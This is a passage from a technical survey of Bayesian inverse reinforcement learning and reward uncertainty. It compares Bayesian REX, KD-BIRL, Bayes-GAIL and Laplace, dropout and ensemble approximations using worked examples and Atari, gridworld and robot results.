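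The posterior samples are less informative than their number suggests. Twelve trajectories yield 66 comparisons but at most 11 independent differences between feature sums, so the ranking constrains at most 11 of the 64 directions in which the weights can vary. In the other directions, the posterior is about as wide as the prior allows. This width is correct given the evidence, but a sampler with small steps takes a long time to explore it. A typical weight has size 0.125, which is 25 times the size of a step. By a rough estimate, the sampler needs over a thousand steps in the unconstrained directions for its position to become roughly independent of where it started, so the whole run provides only about as much information there as a hundred independent draws.

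Brown and Niekum plotted three weights for Breakout and judged that the sampler was moving quickly. They scaled the 65 weights so that their absolute values summed to 1, which made a typical weight only about three times the step size. The plots are therefore weak evidence that the sampler moves quickly in the 2020 version, which kept the same step size for every game except Seaquest. Brown and colleagues do list fast mixing among the assumptions behind their results.

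### What the length constraint does to β

Doubling all the weights has the same effect on the preference likelihood as doubling β. If a set of weights agrees with every comparison, scaling it up always improves the fit, so the weights can grow without limit. Brown and colleagues therefore set β to 1 and fix the length of w at 1, meaning that the squares of the weights sum to 1.

This makes the meaning of β depend on the size of the features. In the example above, the feature sums differ by (2, −1), which has length 2.24. At β = 1, no weight vector of length 1 can give the observed ranking a probability above 0.90. If every feature were ten times larger, that limit would be almost exactly 1. If all weight directions were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the ranking was a mistake would fall from 22% to 2%, even though the evidence is the same.

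Longer trajectories have a similar effect because their feature sums are larger. Atari demonstrations can last thousands of frames, so using β = 1 may amount to treating the ranking as almost certain. The same paper used β = 50 on the small grids, where each trajectory had 20 steps.

The constraint also removes information about the size of a reward. In the one-decision example, a single weight of length 1 can only be 1 or −1. After one ranking of "go" above "stop" at β = 2, the constrained posterior puts 12% probability on −1, while the exact posterior puts 22% on negative rewards. If the rankings split evenly, the exact posterior narrows around zero, but the constrained one stays divided between 1 and −1. This is less of a problem with more features, because weights of length 1 can then give two trajectories equal returns.

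Brown and colleagues add a prior that excludes any weights under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return. They argue that this only shifts the returns and leaves the likelihood ratios unchanged. This would be true if the sampler could add the same constant to every return, but changing the weights generally also changes the differences between returns. In the example, the weights (0.8, −0.6) give returns of 1.8 and −0.4, so the observed ranking has probability 0.90. The prior excludes these weights even though they make the ranking more probable than (0.8, 0.6) does.

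### Results on five Atari games

Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning agent that was still learning to play. For each game, they ranked 12 recordings from different stages of its training by true score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the learning program. They then trained a new agent on the inferred reward for 50 million frames and averaged its score over 30 games.

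T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which Bayesian REX builds on, uses the same preference likelihood but finds a single best-fitting reward network. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. Since GAIL can't use rankings, it learned from ten demonstrations comparable to the best of the 12.

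| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Agents trained on either Bayesian REX reward beat the best demonstration in every game, in Breakout by a factor of 12. Rankings make this possible because they show which demonstrations are better, and the learned reward can extend the trend from worse to better beyond the best demonstration. GAIL trains agents to match the demonstrations, so mediocre demonstrations limit their performance.

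With the mean reward, Bayesian REX also beats T-REX in three of the five games, although its lead in Space Invaders is small compared with the variation between games. This doesn't show that sampling improves the reward, because the T-REX scores come from an earlier paper in which the features had no self-supervised training and the reward was scaled differently for reinforcement learning.

Comparing the two Bayesian REX columns is more useful for judging the value of a posterior. Averaging the samples helped a great deal in Enduro and somewhat in Seaquest and Space Invaders, and made little difference elsewhere. But in the 2019 version, Brown and Niekum found that the most probable reward beat the mean in four of the five games. Ramachandran and Amir's proof supports using the mean only if the posterior is right.

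As with AVRIL and QVIRL, the scores don't test the posterior's spread. Brown and colleagues also use the samples to bound a policy's performance, which uses the uncertainty more directly.

### What the self-supervised tasks contribute

Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with features trained on the ranking task alone and on the four self-supervised tasks alone. The paper labels the columns for mean and most probable reward inconsistently, so the table gives the better of the two scores for each game.

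| Game | Ranking only | Self-supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Adding the self-supervised tasks to the ranking task clearly helped in Beam Rider and hurt in Space Invaders. But the gain in Beam Rider may not be reliable, because Brown and Niekum had also used features trained only on rankings, and their better score in that game was 1,843, less than half of the 4,276 here. Other changes between the two versions evidently mattered more than the extra tasks.

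In the middle column, the sampler still had all 66 comparisons for choosing the weights, yet the Enduro agent scored nothing. Probably no weighted sum of those features tracked the score well enough, and the posterior can't make up for that because it covers only the weights.

### Cues that no sample can contain

Bayesian REX omits the exact reward posterior's uncertainty about which properties of a state matter, because all its samples share the same features. If two states have identical features, every sample gives them the same reward, so the posterior assigns probability 1 to their being equally good. More samples or rankings would not change this while the features stay frozen.

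The learned features may have gaps of this kind. When Brown and colleagues reconstructed Space Invaders screens from the features, the images tracked the enemy ships but didn't seem to track the player's ship. They think the features probably do contain this information and the reconstruction just fails to show it. They list detecting when a relevant feature is missing as future work.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that a missing cue can make a learned reward fail. They trained ordinary reward networks with the preference likelihood and no posterior, then trained simulated robots on the resulting rewards. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network's input included information about the food, but 4% of the time when it didn't,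 because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. The learned reward was responsible for this failure, since a robot that also lacked this information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

If the features of Bayesian REX did not represent the food, a full spoon and an empty one would have the same reward in every sample. This lack of variation would look like confidence that the food does not affect the reward.

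Reward learning can also fail when the input contains the right information. In another task, the robot has to scratch an itch, which means touching the right spot, moving by a minimum distance and not pressing too hard. The reward network received all the measurements needed to identify a scratch, along with 52,326 comparisons, but the robot succeeded only about 1% of the time. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input that showed whether a scratch had taken place. Their network could have learned to combine the measurements, whereas a sampler restricted to the last layer can only reweight the combinations that earlier training produced.

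### When the real cue and a misleading one are both present

A posterior over the weights can help when the features contain the right cue alongside a misleading one. In an example from Tien and colleagues, a robot arm had to reach a target, and fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the training data. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it mostly spun its arm and reached the target 10% of the time, compared with 83% when trained on the true reward.

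Suppose one feature measures progress towards the target and another measures speed, and the better trajectory exceeds the worse one by 3 on both. With weights of length 1 and β = 1, 26% of the posterior puts a negative weight on speed. Some samples would penalise a policy that spins without making progress, which is a useful warning. If speed were the only feature, 5% of the posterior would penalise that policy.

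The warning weakens as similar comparisons accumulate. After ten of them, the share of the posterior with a negative weight on speed falls to 11%, although none of them provides evidence about which feature matters. The length constraint causes part of this drop. The comparisons show that the two weights have a large sum, which is possible at a fixed total length only if they are nearly equal. With independent normal priors and no constraint, the data would not change the uncertainty about the difference between the weights. The constraint therefore makes repeated comparisons create false confidence that both features matter equally. With speed as the only feature, the share of the posterior with a negative weight on speed falls to about one part in ten trillion.

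High accuracy on held-out rankings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two cues are correlated there as well. Data in which the cues vary separately helps. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling (2026)* gets such data from questions about imagined trajectories, whose features it draws independently of one another. Each question compares two trajectories that differ in at most two features. This removes accidental correlations among the listed features, but the questions can't cover a feature that isn't on the list.

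Ranking errors add to the difficulty. The Atari experiments ranked every pair by its true score, which no human judge could match. When Tien and colleagues simulated a user who got about 3% of the pairs wrong, the learned reward stayed accurate on test pairs, but the policy got much worse. Even correct features and a good fit don't guarantee a good policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator (2026)* constructs a single-decision problem in which every reward that maximises the T-REX likelihood leads to a poor choice. The result doesn't cover a posterior, which also gives weight to rewards that fit less well.

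### Alternatives to a frozen network

Freezing the features hurts performance less when there is little data. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features (2025)*, comparison methods with frozen and trainable features performed about equally well after 5 to 10 preference queries, but the trainable ones did better as more answers came in. The paper's own method learns separate features designed to reflect how their importance depends on context, and it worked best with those features frozen, so good features may be worth keeping fixed. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions (2025)* tries to learn better features from what users do while exploring a robot's possible behaviours, then infers a posterior over linear weights from the users' choices.

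The same division is common in language models. For example, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference (2025)* keeps the language model frozen and applies a Laplace approximation to a small final layer of about 512 parameters.

*VRM (2026)*, a reward model for language models, has distributions over both the features and their weights. These distributions describe hidden quantities for an individual prompt and response. The network that produces them still has a single setting of its parameters, so their spread doesn't measure how much the reward model has yet to learn from preferences.

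Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, come closer to sampling the features themselves. They write all the parameters of the reward network as

θ = θ* + A · z

where θ* is the result of a short initial training run, z is a short list of numbers, and A is a fixed matrix that turns changes in z into changes throughout the network. A can consist of the main directions in which the parameters moved during the initial training, or of random directions. The method keeps a normal distribution over z and updates it after each new preference with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the preference likelihood by a straight line around the current estimate.

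Because A affects every layer, two samples can differ in their features as well as in the weights on them. Zhou and Biyik report that, on simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat four other approximate Bayesian methods in calibration and in the number of preferences it needed. The method still explores only a small part of the space of possible networks. If the initial training ignored a cue and none of the chosen directions adds it, every sample will lack that cue here too.

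## Likelihoods estimated from solved examples or from a discriminator

Even without ranked trajectories, a program can avoid running a planner inside the sampler by solving a set of planning problems before inference begins. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. Its method, KD-BIRL, can approximate the reward posterior when only a few rewards are unknown.

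Another approach builds on GAIL, the imitation method compared with Bayesian REX on the Atari games. GAIL's classifier, called a discriminator, supplies the apprentice's reward. *A Bayesian Approach to Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Jeon, Seo and Kim, 2018) samples several discriminators instead of training one. These samples approximate a distribution other than the reward posterior.

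### Solving the planning problems in advance

KD-BIRL has four steps:

1. Choose a set of reward functions that covers the plausible range.
2. Run forward planning for each one, let the resulting agent act in the environment, and store its states and actions.
3. To evaluate a candidate reward, look at the stored rewards that resemble it and estimate how often their agents did what the demonstrator did.
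4. Multiply these estimates over all demonstrated steps, multiply by the prior, and sample from the result with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

The estimate in step 3 is a weighted average:

P(s, a | R) ≈ Σ_j K( d_s((s, a), (s_j, a_j)) / h ) · K′( d_r(R, R_j) / h′ ) / Σ_j K′( d_r(R, R_j) / h′ )

The sums run over the stored steps. Step j consists of a state s_j, an action a_j and the reward function R_j of the agent that took the action. K and K′ are bell-shaped functions called kernels, d_s measures the distance between two state-action pairs, and d_r measures the distance between two reward functions. The widths h and h′ set how quickly a stored step's influence falls with distance.

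In the one-decision example, suppose the stock contains agents with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for "go", who chose it 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. For a candidate reward of 0.5 and a kernel width of 0.5, their weights are 0.01, 0.61 and 0.61. The weighted average is 0.68, while the true probability is 0.73. (The worked examples in this section are original calculations.)

For a candidate reward of 5, almost all the weight falls on the agent with reward 1, so the estimate is 0.88. The true probability is above 0.9999, but the calculation gives no sign that the stock of solved examples has no reward close to 5.

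This approach allows the agents in the stock to follow any model of behaviour, even one with no formula for its likelihood. For example, Mandyam and colleagues suggest using existing simulations of movement. In their experiments, the stored agents act optimally.

Their 2023 preprint also argues that likelihoods based on Q-values can produce irrational updates, where evidence against a set of rewards makes that set more probable. The preprint's counterexample depends on an arithmetic error, because it gives e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) as 0.3873 when the correct value is 0.269. The correct value is below the 0.378 used for comparison, so the example satisfies the condition it was supposed to violate. The Boltzmann likelihood with its full denominator is an ordinary probability distribution over actions, so Bayes' rule applies to it.

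### Which rewards count as similar

Mandyam and colleagues mostly use Euclidean distance for both d_s and d_r. On their grids, they represent each tile as a one-hot vector, so any two different tiles are √2 apart. A stored visit to one tile therefore gives the same support to a visit to a neighbouring tile as to a visit to the far corner.

Euclidean distance between rewards also poorly predicts differences in behaviour. On a 25-tile grid where episodes never end, adding 0.2 to every reward moves the reward vector by 1 but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A tiny change to one reward can alter the optimal policy if two routes are nearly tied.

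KD-BIRL also differs from the Boltzmann likelihood by estimating the joint probability of a state and an action, so the states the demonstrator visited count as evidence too. These visits can be informative, but they also depend on where each episode starts. If the demonstrator and the stored agents start in different states, the method will attribute some of the resulting difference to the reward.

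Step 4 also treats successive states as independent, although each state largely determines the next. An agent that waits at its goal for 100 steps therefore appears to provide far more evidence than one recorded for 10 steps.

### What the consistency theorem requires

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimated likelihood converges to the true one as the stock of solved examples grows. The proof requires the stored rewards to cover the whole space of rewards and the true densities to be twice differentiable. The kernel widths must also shrink, but slowly enough that the number of stored steps near each candidate keeps growing.

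The smoothness condition conflicts with the assumption that agents act optimally. In the one-decision example, an optimal agent never chooses "go" when r is negative and always does when r is positive. The probability of choosing "go" jumps from 0 to 1 at r = 0, so it has no derivative there. A Boltzmann agent wouldn't cause this problem.

The main theorem also shows that, as the stock and the number of demonstrations grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one. It requires a bounded, closed space of rewards and a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true behaviour. If the agent in the one-decision example were optimal, the theorem would guarantee only that the posterior concentrates on positive values of r, since every positive r leads to the same choices.

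The proof first replaces the estimated likelihood with the true one and then lets the number of demonstrations grow, so it doesn't establish how large the stock must be for a given number of demonstrations. This matters because a fixed kernel width introduces an error that more demonstrations can't remove. The next table assumes an unlimited stock of Boltzmann agents, spread evenly over all values of r, with β = 2 and the usual standard normal prior.

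| Kernel width | Mean of r after one "go" | Standard deviation | Value of r inferred from unlimited demonstrations when the true r is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.6 |

Smoothing averages over nearby agents, which makes the behaviour at each r look more random than it is. Only an r larger than the true value can then explain an agent that picks "go" 88% of the time. With one observation, smoothing makes the method only slightly conservative, but with many, the posterior becomes very narrow around the wrong value.

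### How the stock grows with the number of rewards

Narrow kernels need stored reward functions close to every candidate. If each unknown reward value lies between 0 and 1, and "close" means within 0.1 on every value, then with two unknowns about 1 in 25 randomly chosen reward functions is close to a given candidate. Each further unknown divides that share by five.

The standard error formulas in the paper's appendix lead to the same conclusion. With p dimensions, m stored samples and the best available kernel width, the average squared error falls in proportion to m^(−4/(p + 4)). The last column below gives the factor by which m must grow to cut that error to a tenth, with p counting only the reward dimensions.

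| Unknown rewards or weights | Share of the stock close to a candidate | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 56 times |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 100 times |
| 25 | 1 in 3 × 10^17 | 18 million times |
| 100 | 1 in 8 × 10^69 | 10^26 times |

Recording more steps from agents already in the set of solved examples doesn't help much, because those agents cover only a few rewards. Filling the gaps requires new rewards, and each new reward requires forward planning.

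Mandyam and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features, as in Bayesian REX. The stock of solved examples then has to cover only the possible weights, however many states there are. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 separate tile rewards, but only two unknown weights if the features are a tile's horizontal and vertical coordinates. But the posterior again can't include any reward that isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features.

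### Gridworlds and simulated patients

The first experiment uses four tiles, of which only the last has a reward of 1. Samples from KD-BIRL and from Ramachandran and Amir's method were more concentrated around the true rewards than AVRIL's were. But samples can be close to the true rewards and still approximate the posterior poorly. If the demonstrations showed only that the last tile has the highest reward, the exact posterior under the uniform prior would have a mean of 0.8 for that tile and 0.4 for each of the others. Samples that put the other three rewards close to 0 would then understate the uncertainty that the demonstrations leave.

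The next test, on a 4-by-4 grid, measured the expected value difference, which is the return lost under the true reward when an agent follows the optimal policy for a sampled reward. For the same number of planning runs, KD-BIRL's samples had a smaller loss than those from Ramachandran and Amir's method. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the older method needs one planning run per step and had too few steps to converge.

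The measure also favours overconfident methods. In the one-decision example, if the true reward is 1, samples from the exact posterior lose 0.22 on average, because "stop" is the best choice under 22% of them. A method that returned only the number 0.61 would lose nothing.

On a 5-by-5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, KD-BIRL's posterior mean was highest at the correct tile but noticeably wrong at two others. Mandyam and colleagues take this as a sign that the kernels work poorly with so many rewards. The table above is consistent with that explanation, but other reward functions that explain the same behaviour may also be high at those two tiles. A comparison with exact posterior samples could have shown whether the kernels caused the error.

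On the 10-by-10 grid, the feature version recovered the signs and relative sizes of the two weights. The true weights were (1, 1) in one test and (−1, 1) in the other. In the first test, the prior mean was 0.5 for each weight, so the prior already leaned towards the right answer. The demonstrations also contain little information about relative size, because an optimal agent goes to the same corner for any two positive weights, and the order of its moves depends only on which weight is larger.

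The largest experiment uses a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The simulator has 24 treatments and describes each patient with 46 measurements. A variational autoencoder compresses these measurements and the treatment into three features. In four tests with different true weights, KD-BIRL had a lower expected value difference than AVRIL, especially with fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps. The paper plots these results but does not list the values.

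This setting favours KD-BIRL. The simulator normally gives a reward of 15 for discharging a patient and −15 for a death, but Mandyam and colleagues replaced this with a weighted sum of the same three features that KD-BIRL receives, so the rewards it could infer were certain to include the true one. They also trained new policies on KD-BIRL's sampled rewards to score it, but judged AVRIL by the actions of its own agent. KD-BIRL needs a simulator to build its stock of solved examples, whereas AVRIL can learn from hospital records alone.

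Mandyam and colleagues propose replacing the kernels with other density estimators, such as diffusion models, that may work better with many unknowns. Bajgar and colleagues did not include KD-BIRL in their tests of QVIRL, so it is unknown how the two compare on the same problem.

### Several discriminators instead of one

GAIL doesn't solve a planning problem for each reward function either. Its discriminator D(s, a) estimates the probability that a step came from the apprentice rather than the demonstrator. The apprentice then goes through one round of reinforcement learning with log D(s, a) as the penalty for each step, which is lowest for steps that look like the demonstrator's. The discriminator then trains on the apprentice's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

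Jeon and colleagues hold the apprentice's current policy fixed and define a posterior over the discriminator's parameters φ:

posterior(φ) ∝ prior(φ) · E_A[ Π D_φ(s, a) ] · E_E[ Π (1 − D_φ(s, a)) ]

Each product runs over the steps of one trajectory. E_A averages over the apprentice's trajectories and E_E over the demonstrator's. Discriminators that label both kinds of trajectory correctly have a high probability.

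The method, Bayes-GAIL, keeps five discriminators with different random starting points and updates them by Stein variational gradient descent:

φ_k ← φ_k + (α/5) · Σ_j [ k(φ_j, φ_k) · ∇log posterior(φ_j) + ∇_φj k(φ_j, φ_k) ]

Here α is the step size, and the kernel k is larger for discriminators with similar parameters. The first term moves each discriminator towards higher posterior probability, using the slopes at all five. The second term pushes similar discriminators apart so they don't all end up at the same peak. With only one discriminator, the second term vanishes and the update just climbs to a peak of the posterior. The apprentice trains on the average of the five costs.

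### A posterior that depends on the apprentice

These five discriminators don't approximate the reward posterior, because the best discriminator depends on what the apprentice currently does. In the one-decision example, suppose the true reward for "go" is 1, so a demonstrator with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time. If the discriminator is ideal and the reward is minus the cost, it changes as follows while the apprentice learns:

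| Apprentice's probability of "go" | Reward for "go" minus reward for "stop" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 88% | 0 |
| 95% | −0.56 |

The demonstrator's goal is the same in all three rows. The reward only serves to adjust the apprentice's behaviour towards the demonstrator's. It becomes flat once the two match, so a new agent trained on that final reward would learn nothing.

The spread of this posterior also doesn't reflect how many demonstrations there are. Because the formula averages over trajectories instead of multiplying their probabilities, ten identical demonstrations give the same posterior as one.

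Five samples would be too few in any case. With the paper's network sizes, each discriminator has roughly 12,000 to 50,000 parameters, and five points can differ along at most four directions in that space. The experiments also use a flat prior over the parameters, which doesn't define a proper posterior, because very large weights saturate the network without reducing its likelihood to zero, so the total probability is infinite.

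### Tests of imitation only

Jeon and colleagues tested Bayes-GAIL on five simulated robots. It received at most 240 demonstrations for the humanoid and 25 for each of the others. They compared it with the original GAIL and with a version they tuned, partly by training the discriminator five times per round. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over 50 trajectories.

| Robot | Original GAIL | Tuned GAIL | Bayes-GAIL |
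|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,561 ± 3 | 3,595 ± 6 | 3,614 ± 10 |
| Walker | 6,832 ± 255 | 7,011 ± 25 | 7,017 ± 33 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,840 ± 95 | 5,023 ± 81 | 4,971 ± 363 |
| Ant | 4,133 ± 879 | 4,759 ± 416 | 4,809 ± 78 |
| Humanoid | 10,362 ± 61 | 10,330 ± 59 | 10,388 ± 99 |

Tuning accounts for most of the improvement over the original, and sampling discriminators adds little to the final scores. In a second experiment, the apprentice practiced for only 1,000 or 5,000 steps per round instead of 50,000. Bayes-GAIL and tuned GAIL learned about equally fast on the hopper, but Bayes-GAIL learned faster on the more complex robots. Faster learning would be useful on a physical robot, where practice is slow and expensive.

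Neither experiment tests the uncertainty estimates. The apprentice uses only the average of the five costs, and Jeon and colleagues don't check whether the discriminators disagree more where the apprentice is wrong. They also don't compare Bayes-GAIL with five discriminators trained separately, so the faster learning may come from averaging several networks rather than from sampling a posterior.

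One proposal is to sample the apprentice's policy as well as the discriminators. AVRIL, ValueWalk and QVIRL instead learn Q-values from the demonstrations, so the rewards they infer don't fade as the apprentice improves.

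## What ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations stand for

Ordinary training gives one reward network, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the data plus a penalty on squared weights. If the prior over the weights is normal, that penalty is the negative log of the prior, so training ends at a peak of the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In the one-decision example, the peak is at 0.52.

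A peak has no spread, but Laplace approximations, dropout and ensembles are inexpensive ways to add one.

### A bell curve around the best fit

A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting parameters θ*:

q(θ) = N(θ*, H⁻¹), where H = −∇² log( prior(θ) · likelihood(θ) ) at θ = θ*

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. The more sharply the posterior bends at its peak, the narrower the approximation. The approximation is exact for a normal posterior, and good when the posterior has a single peak and there is enough data to make that peak nearly symmetric.

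In the one-decision example, the prior contributes 1 to the curvature and the observation contributes β² · p · (1 − p), where p = 0.74 is the fitted probability of "go". The total is 1.77, so the standard deviation is 1/√1.77 = 0.75, slightly below the exact 0.80. Laplace gives a 24% probability that r is negative, compared with the correct 22%. (The small worked examples in this section are original calculations.)

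A Laplace approximation can be much less accurate in the tails than in its mean and standard deviation. After ten observations of "go", it gives a mean of 1.32 and a standard deviation of 0.54, fairly close to the exact 1.49 and 0.57. But the exact posterior is now lopsided, because ten such choices nearly rule out negative rewards while leaving large positive ones plausible. The Laplace approximation is symmetric and puts 0.7% of its probability on negative rewards, more than 20 times the exact 0.03%.

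For a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, learned from rankings, the Hessian has a simple form:

H = I/s² + β² · Σ p(1 − p) · ΔΔᵀ

Here s² is the prior variance of each weight, Δ is the difference between two trajectories' feature sums, and p is the fitted probability of the observed ranking. In the earlier pair, the feature sums differ by (2, −1). With β and s both 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.73 along (2, −1) but stays at 1 along (1, 2), because moving the weights in that direction doesn't change which trajectory scores higher.

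A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so users need a smaller version. *Laplace Redux* (2021), which introduced a software package for these approximations, describes several:

- The last-layer form fixes every earlier layer at its best fit and applies the formula only to the final weights. With 64 features, H has 4,096 entries. Like Bayesian REX, this form leaves out uncertainty about the features.
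- The diagonal form ignores all correlations between weights.
- The Kronecker form treats layers as independent and builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices.
- Low-rank forms keep only the directions in which the data bend the posterior most.

In the low-rank approximation, H is I/s² + Σ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, where the sum covers only the largest curvatures λᵢ. The variance along direction vᵢ is then 1/(1/s² + λᵢ), and directions orthogonal to all the vᵢ keep the prior variance s². The approximation is often reasonable because many of a network's curvatures are close to zero, as *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

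But some of those flat directions leave the network's output unchanged only for very small steps, as Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. Along these directions, a Laplace sample takes steps as wide as the prior, so it may land on weights that fit the data badly. Linearised Laplace avoids this by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the best fit. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that it typically performs better.

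### Networks with units switched off

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Normally all the units are on after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, continue to switch units off at random. They run the same input through the network many times, with a new random selection each time, and use the average output as the prediction. They estimate the uncertainty as the variance of the outputs plus a constant for noise in the data.

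Their justification is a form of variational inference. The approximating family consists of networks with randomly missing units, and the posterior belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a layered probabilistic model that the network imitates. Gal and Ghahramani show that ordinary dropout training approximately minimises the KL divergence between the two. This requires dropout before every layer of weights and a penalty of the right size:

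λ = p · l² / (2Nτ)

where p is the probability of keeping a unit, l sets the width of the prior, N is the number of data points and τ is the precision of the data. The penalty must therefore shrink as data accumulate.

Even with the right penalty, the approximation can be poor because the approximating family is so restricted. Suppose the reward in the one-decision example is a single weight m that dropout keeps half the time, so a sampled reward is either m or 0. With Gal and Ghahramani's penalty, the best m is 0.52, so the samples have mean 0.26 and standard deviation 0.26, and none of them is negative. After ten observations of "go", m rises to 1.32 and the standard deviation rises to 0.66, whereas the exact posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.80 to 0.57. With unlimited choices from an agent whose true reward is 1, half the samples would be 1 and half would be 0.

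A large network does better than this single weight because the effects of missing units partly average out. But the spread then depends on the number of units and how the network combines them, which have nothing to do with the evidence about the reward. Gal and Ghahramani's own test on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide shows a similar dependence. Dropout marked the network's poor predictions far from the data as uncertain. But for a network with a different activation function, they had to draw a band of eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible.

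Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, so a user couldn't tell from it whether the network had seen the evidence once or a thousand times. Their proof holds the penalty fixed, as users often do, while Gal and Ghahramani's formula would reduce it. Reducing the penalty changes the fitted weights but not the share of units that dropout removes, so the spread still need not shrink. Later versions of dropout tune this share to the data, which Osband and colleagues acknowledge as an improvement.

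### Where an ensemble's disagreement comes from

An ensemble of reward networks is a set of K networks, usually five to a few dozen, with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The mean of their outputs is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation of their outputs is the uncertainty. As a distribution over parameters, the ensemble assigns probability 1/K to each network's trained parameters.

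Each network in an ensemble should be at a peak of the posterior, so the networks can't disagree if there is only one peak. In the one-decision example, the log posterior curves downwards everywhere, so it has only one peak. Every run that includes the prior as a penalty ends at 0.52, wherever it starts, and the ensemble's spread is zero. The same would happen to weights on frozen features if the prior were normal. Without the penalty, the fit to a single "go" keeps improving as r grows, and any disagreement would only reflect when each run stopped.

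Members of an ordinary ensemble disagree because a deep network's posterior usually has many peaks, and different random starts can lead to different ones. How much they disagree depends on the architecture and the training procedure as well as the data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested such ensembles on graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects such as road sensors. It found that the members made nearly identical predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. Ensembling improved log-likelihood on shifted data by less than 3%. Low disagreement between reward networks may likewise mean only that training reaches similar solutions each time.

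Resampling the data is another source of disagreement. In the statistical bootstrap, each network trains on a dataset of the original size, drawn from the original with replacement, so some examples repeat and others are left out. In the one-decision example, if the agent chose "go" five times and "stop" five times, the fitted rewards have a standard deviation of 0.31, the same as the exact posterior. But if all ten choices were "go", every resample is identical, so the fitted rewards are too and their standard deviation is zero.

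Osband and colleagues object that the bootstrap has no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data, and they add one with randomised priors. For a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, they prove that the following steps give an exact posterior sample:

1. Add random noise to each observation, with the same variance as the noise in the data.
2. Draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior.
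3. Fit the noisy data with a penalty on the distance from θ̃ instead of the distance from zero.

Suppose a single unknown has a standard normal prior, and we observe y = 1 with noise of variance 1. Each fit returns the average of the prior draw and the observation with fresh noise added. This average has mean 0.5 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, which match the exact posterior. With the prior draw alone, the variance would be only 0.25, so both kinds of randomness are necessary.

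For neural networks, Osband and colleagues add the output of a fixed, untrained random network to each ensemble member's output. Training cancels the random network's effect where there are data, but elsewhere the effect remains and keeps the members' predictions different. In their reinforcement learning experiments, ensembles with this addition did much better than those without it. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks. In these, the random network determines how wide the uncertainty is away from the data, much as a prior would.

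The next table shows the results of applying the stand-ins to the one-decision example. Each entry gives the mean of r followed by its standard deviation. The resampling results are for an unlimited number of networks.

| | One "go" | Ten "go" | Five "go", five "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.61, 0.80 | 1.49, 0.57 | 0, 0.31 |
| Laplace | 0.52, 0.75 | 1.32, 0.54 | 0, 0.30 |
| Dropout, keeping half | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.66, 0.66 | 0, 0 |
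| Ensemble, restarts only | 0.52, 0 | 1.32, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ensemble, resampled data | 0.52, 0 | 1.32, 0 | 0, 0.31 |
| Ensemble, resampled data and random priors | 0.58, 0.62 | 1.38, 0.33 | 0, 0.33 |

The Laplace approximation is the most accurate here, but the example suits it because the posterior has a single, smooth peak. Random priors restore most of the missing spread after one "go" but only a little over half of it after ten, because resampling adds no noise when all the choices agree.

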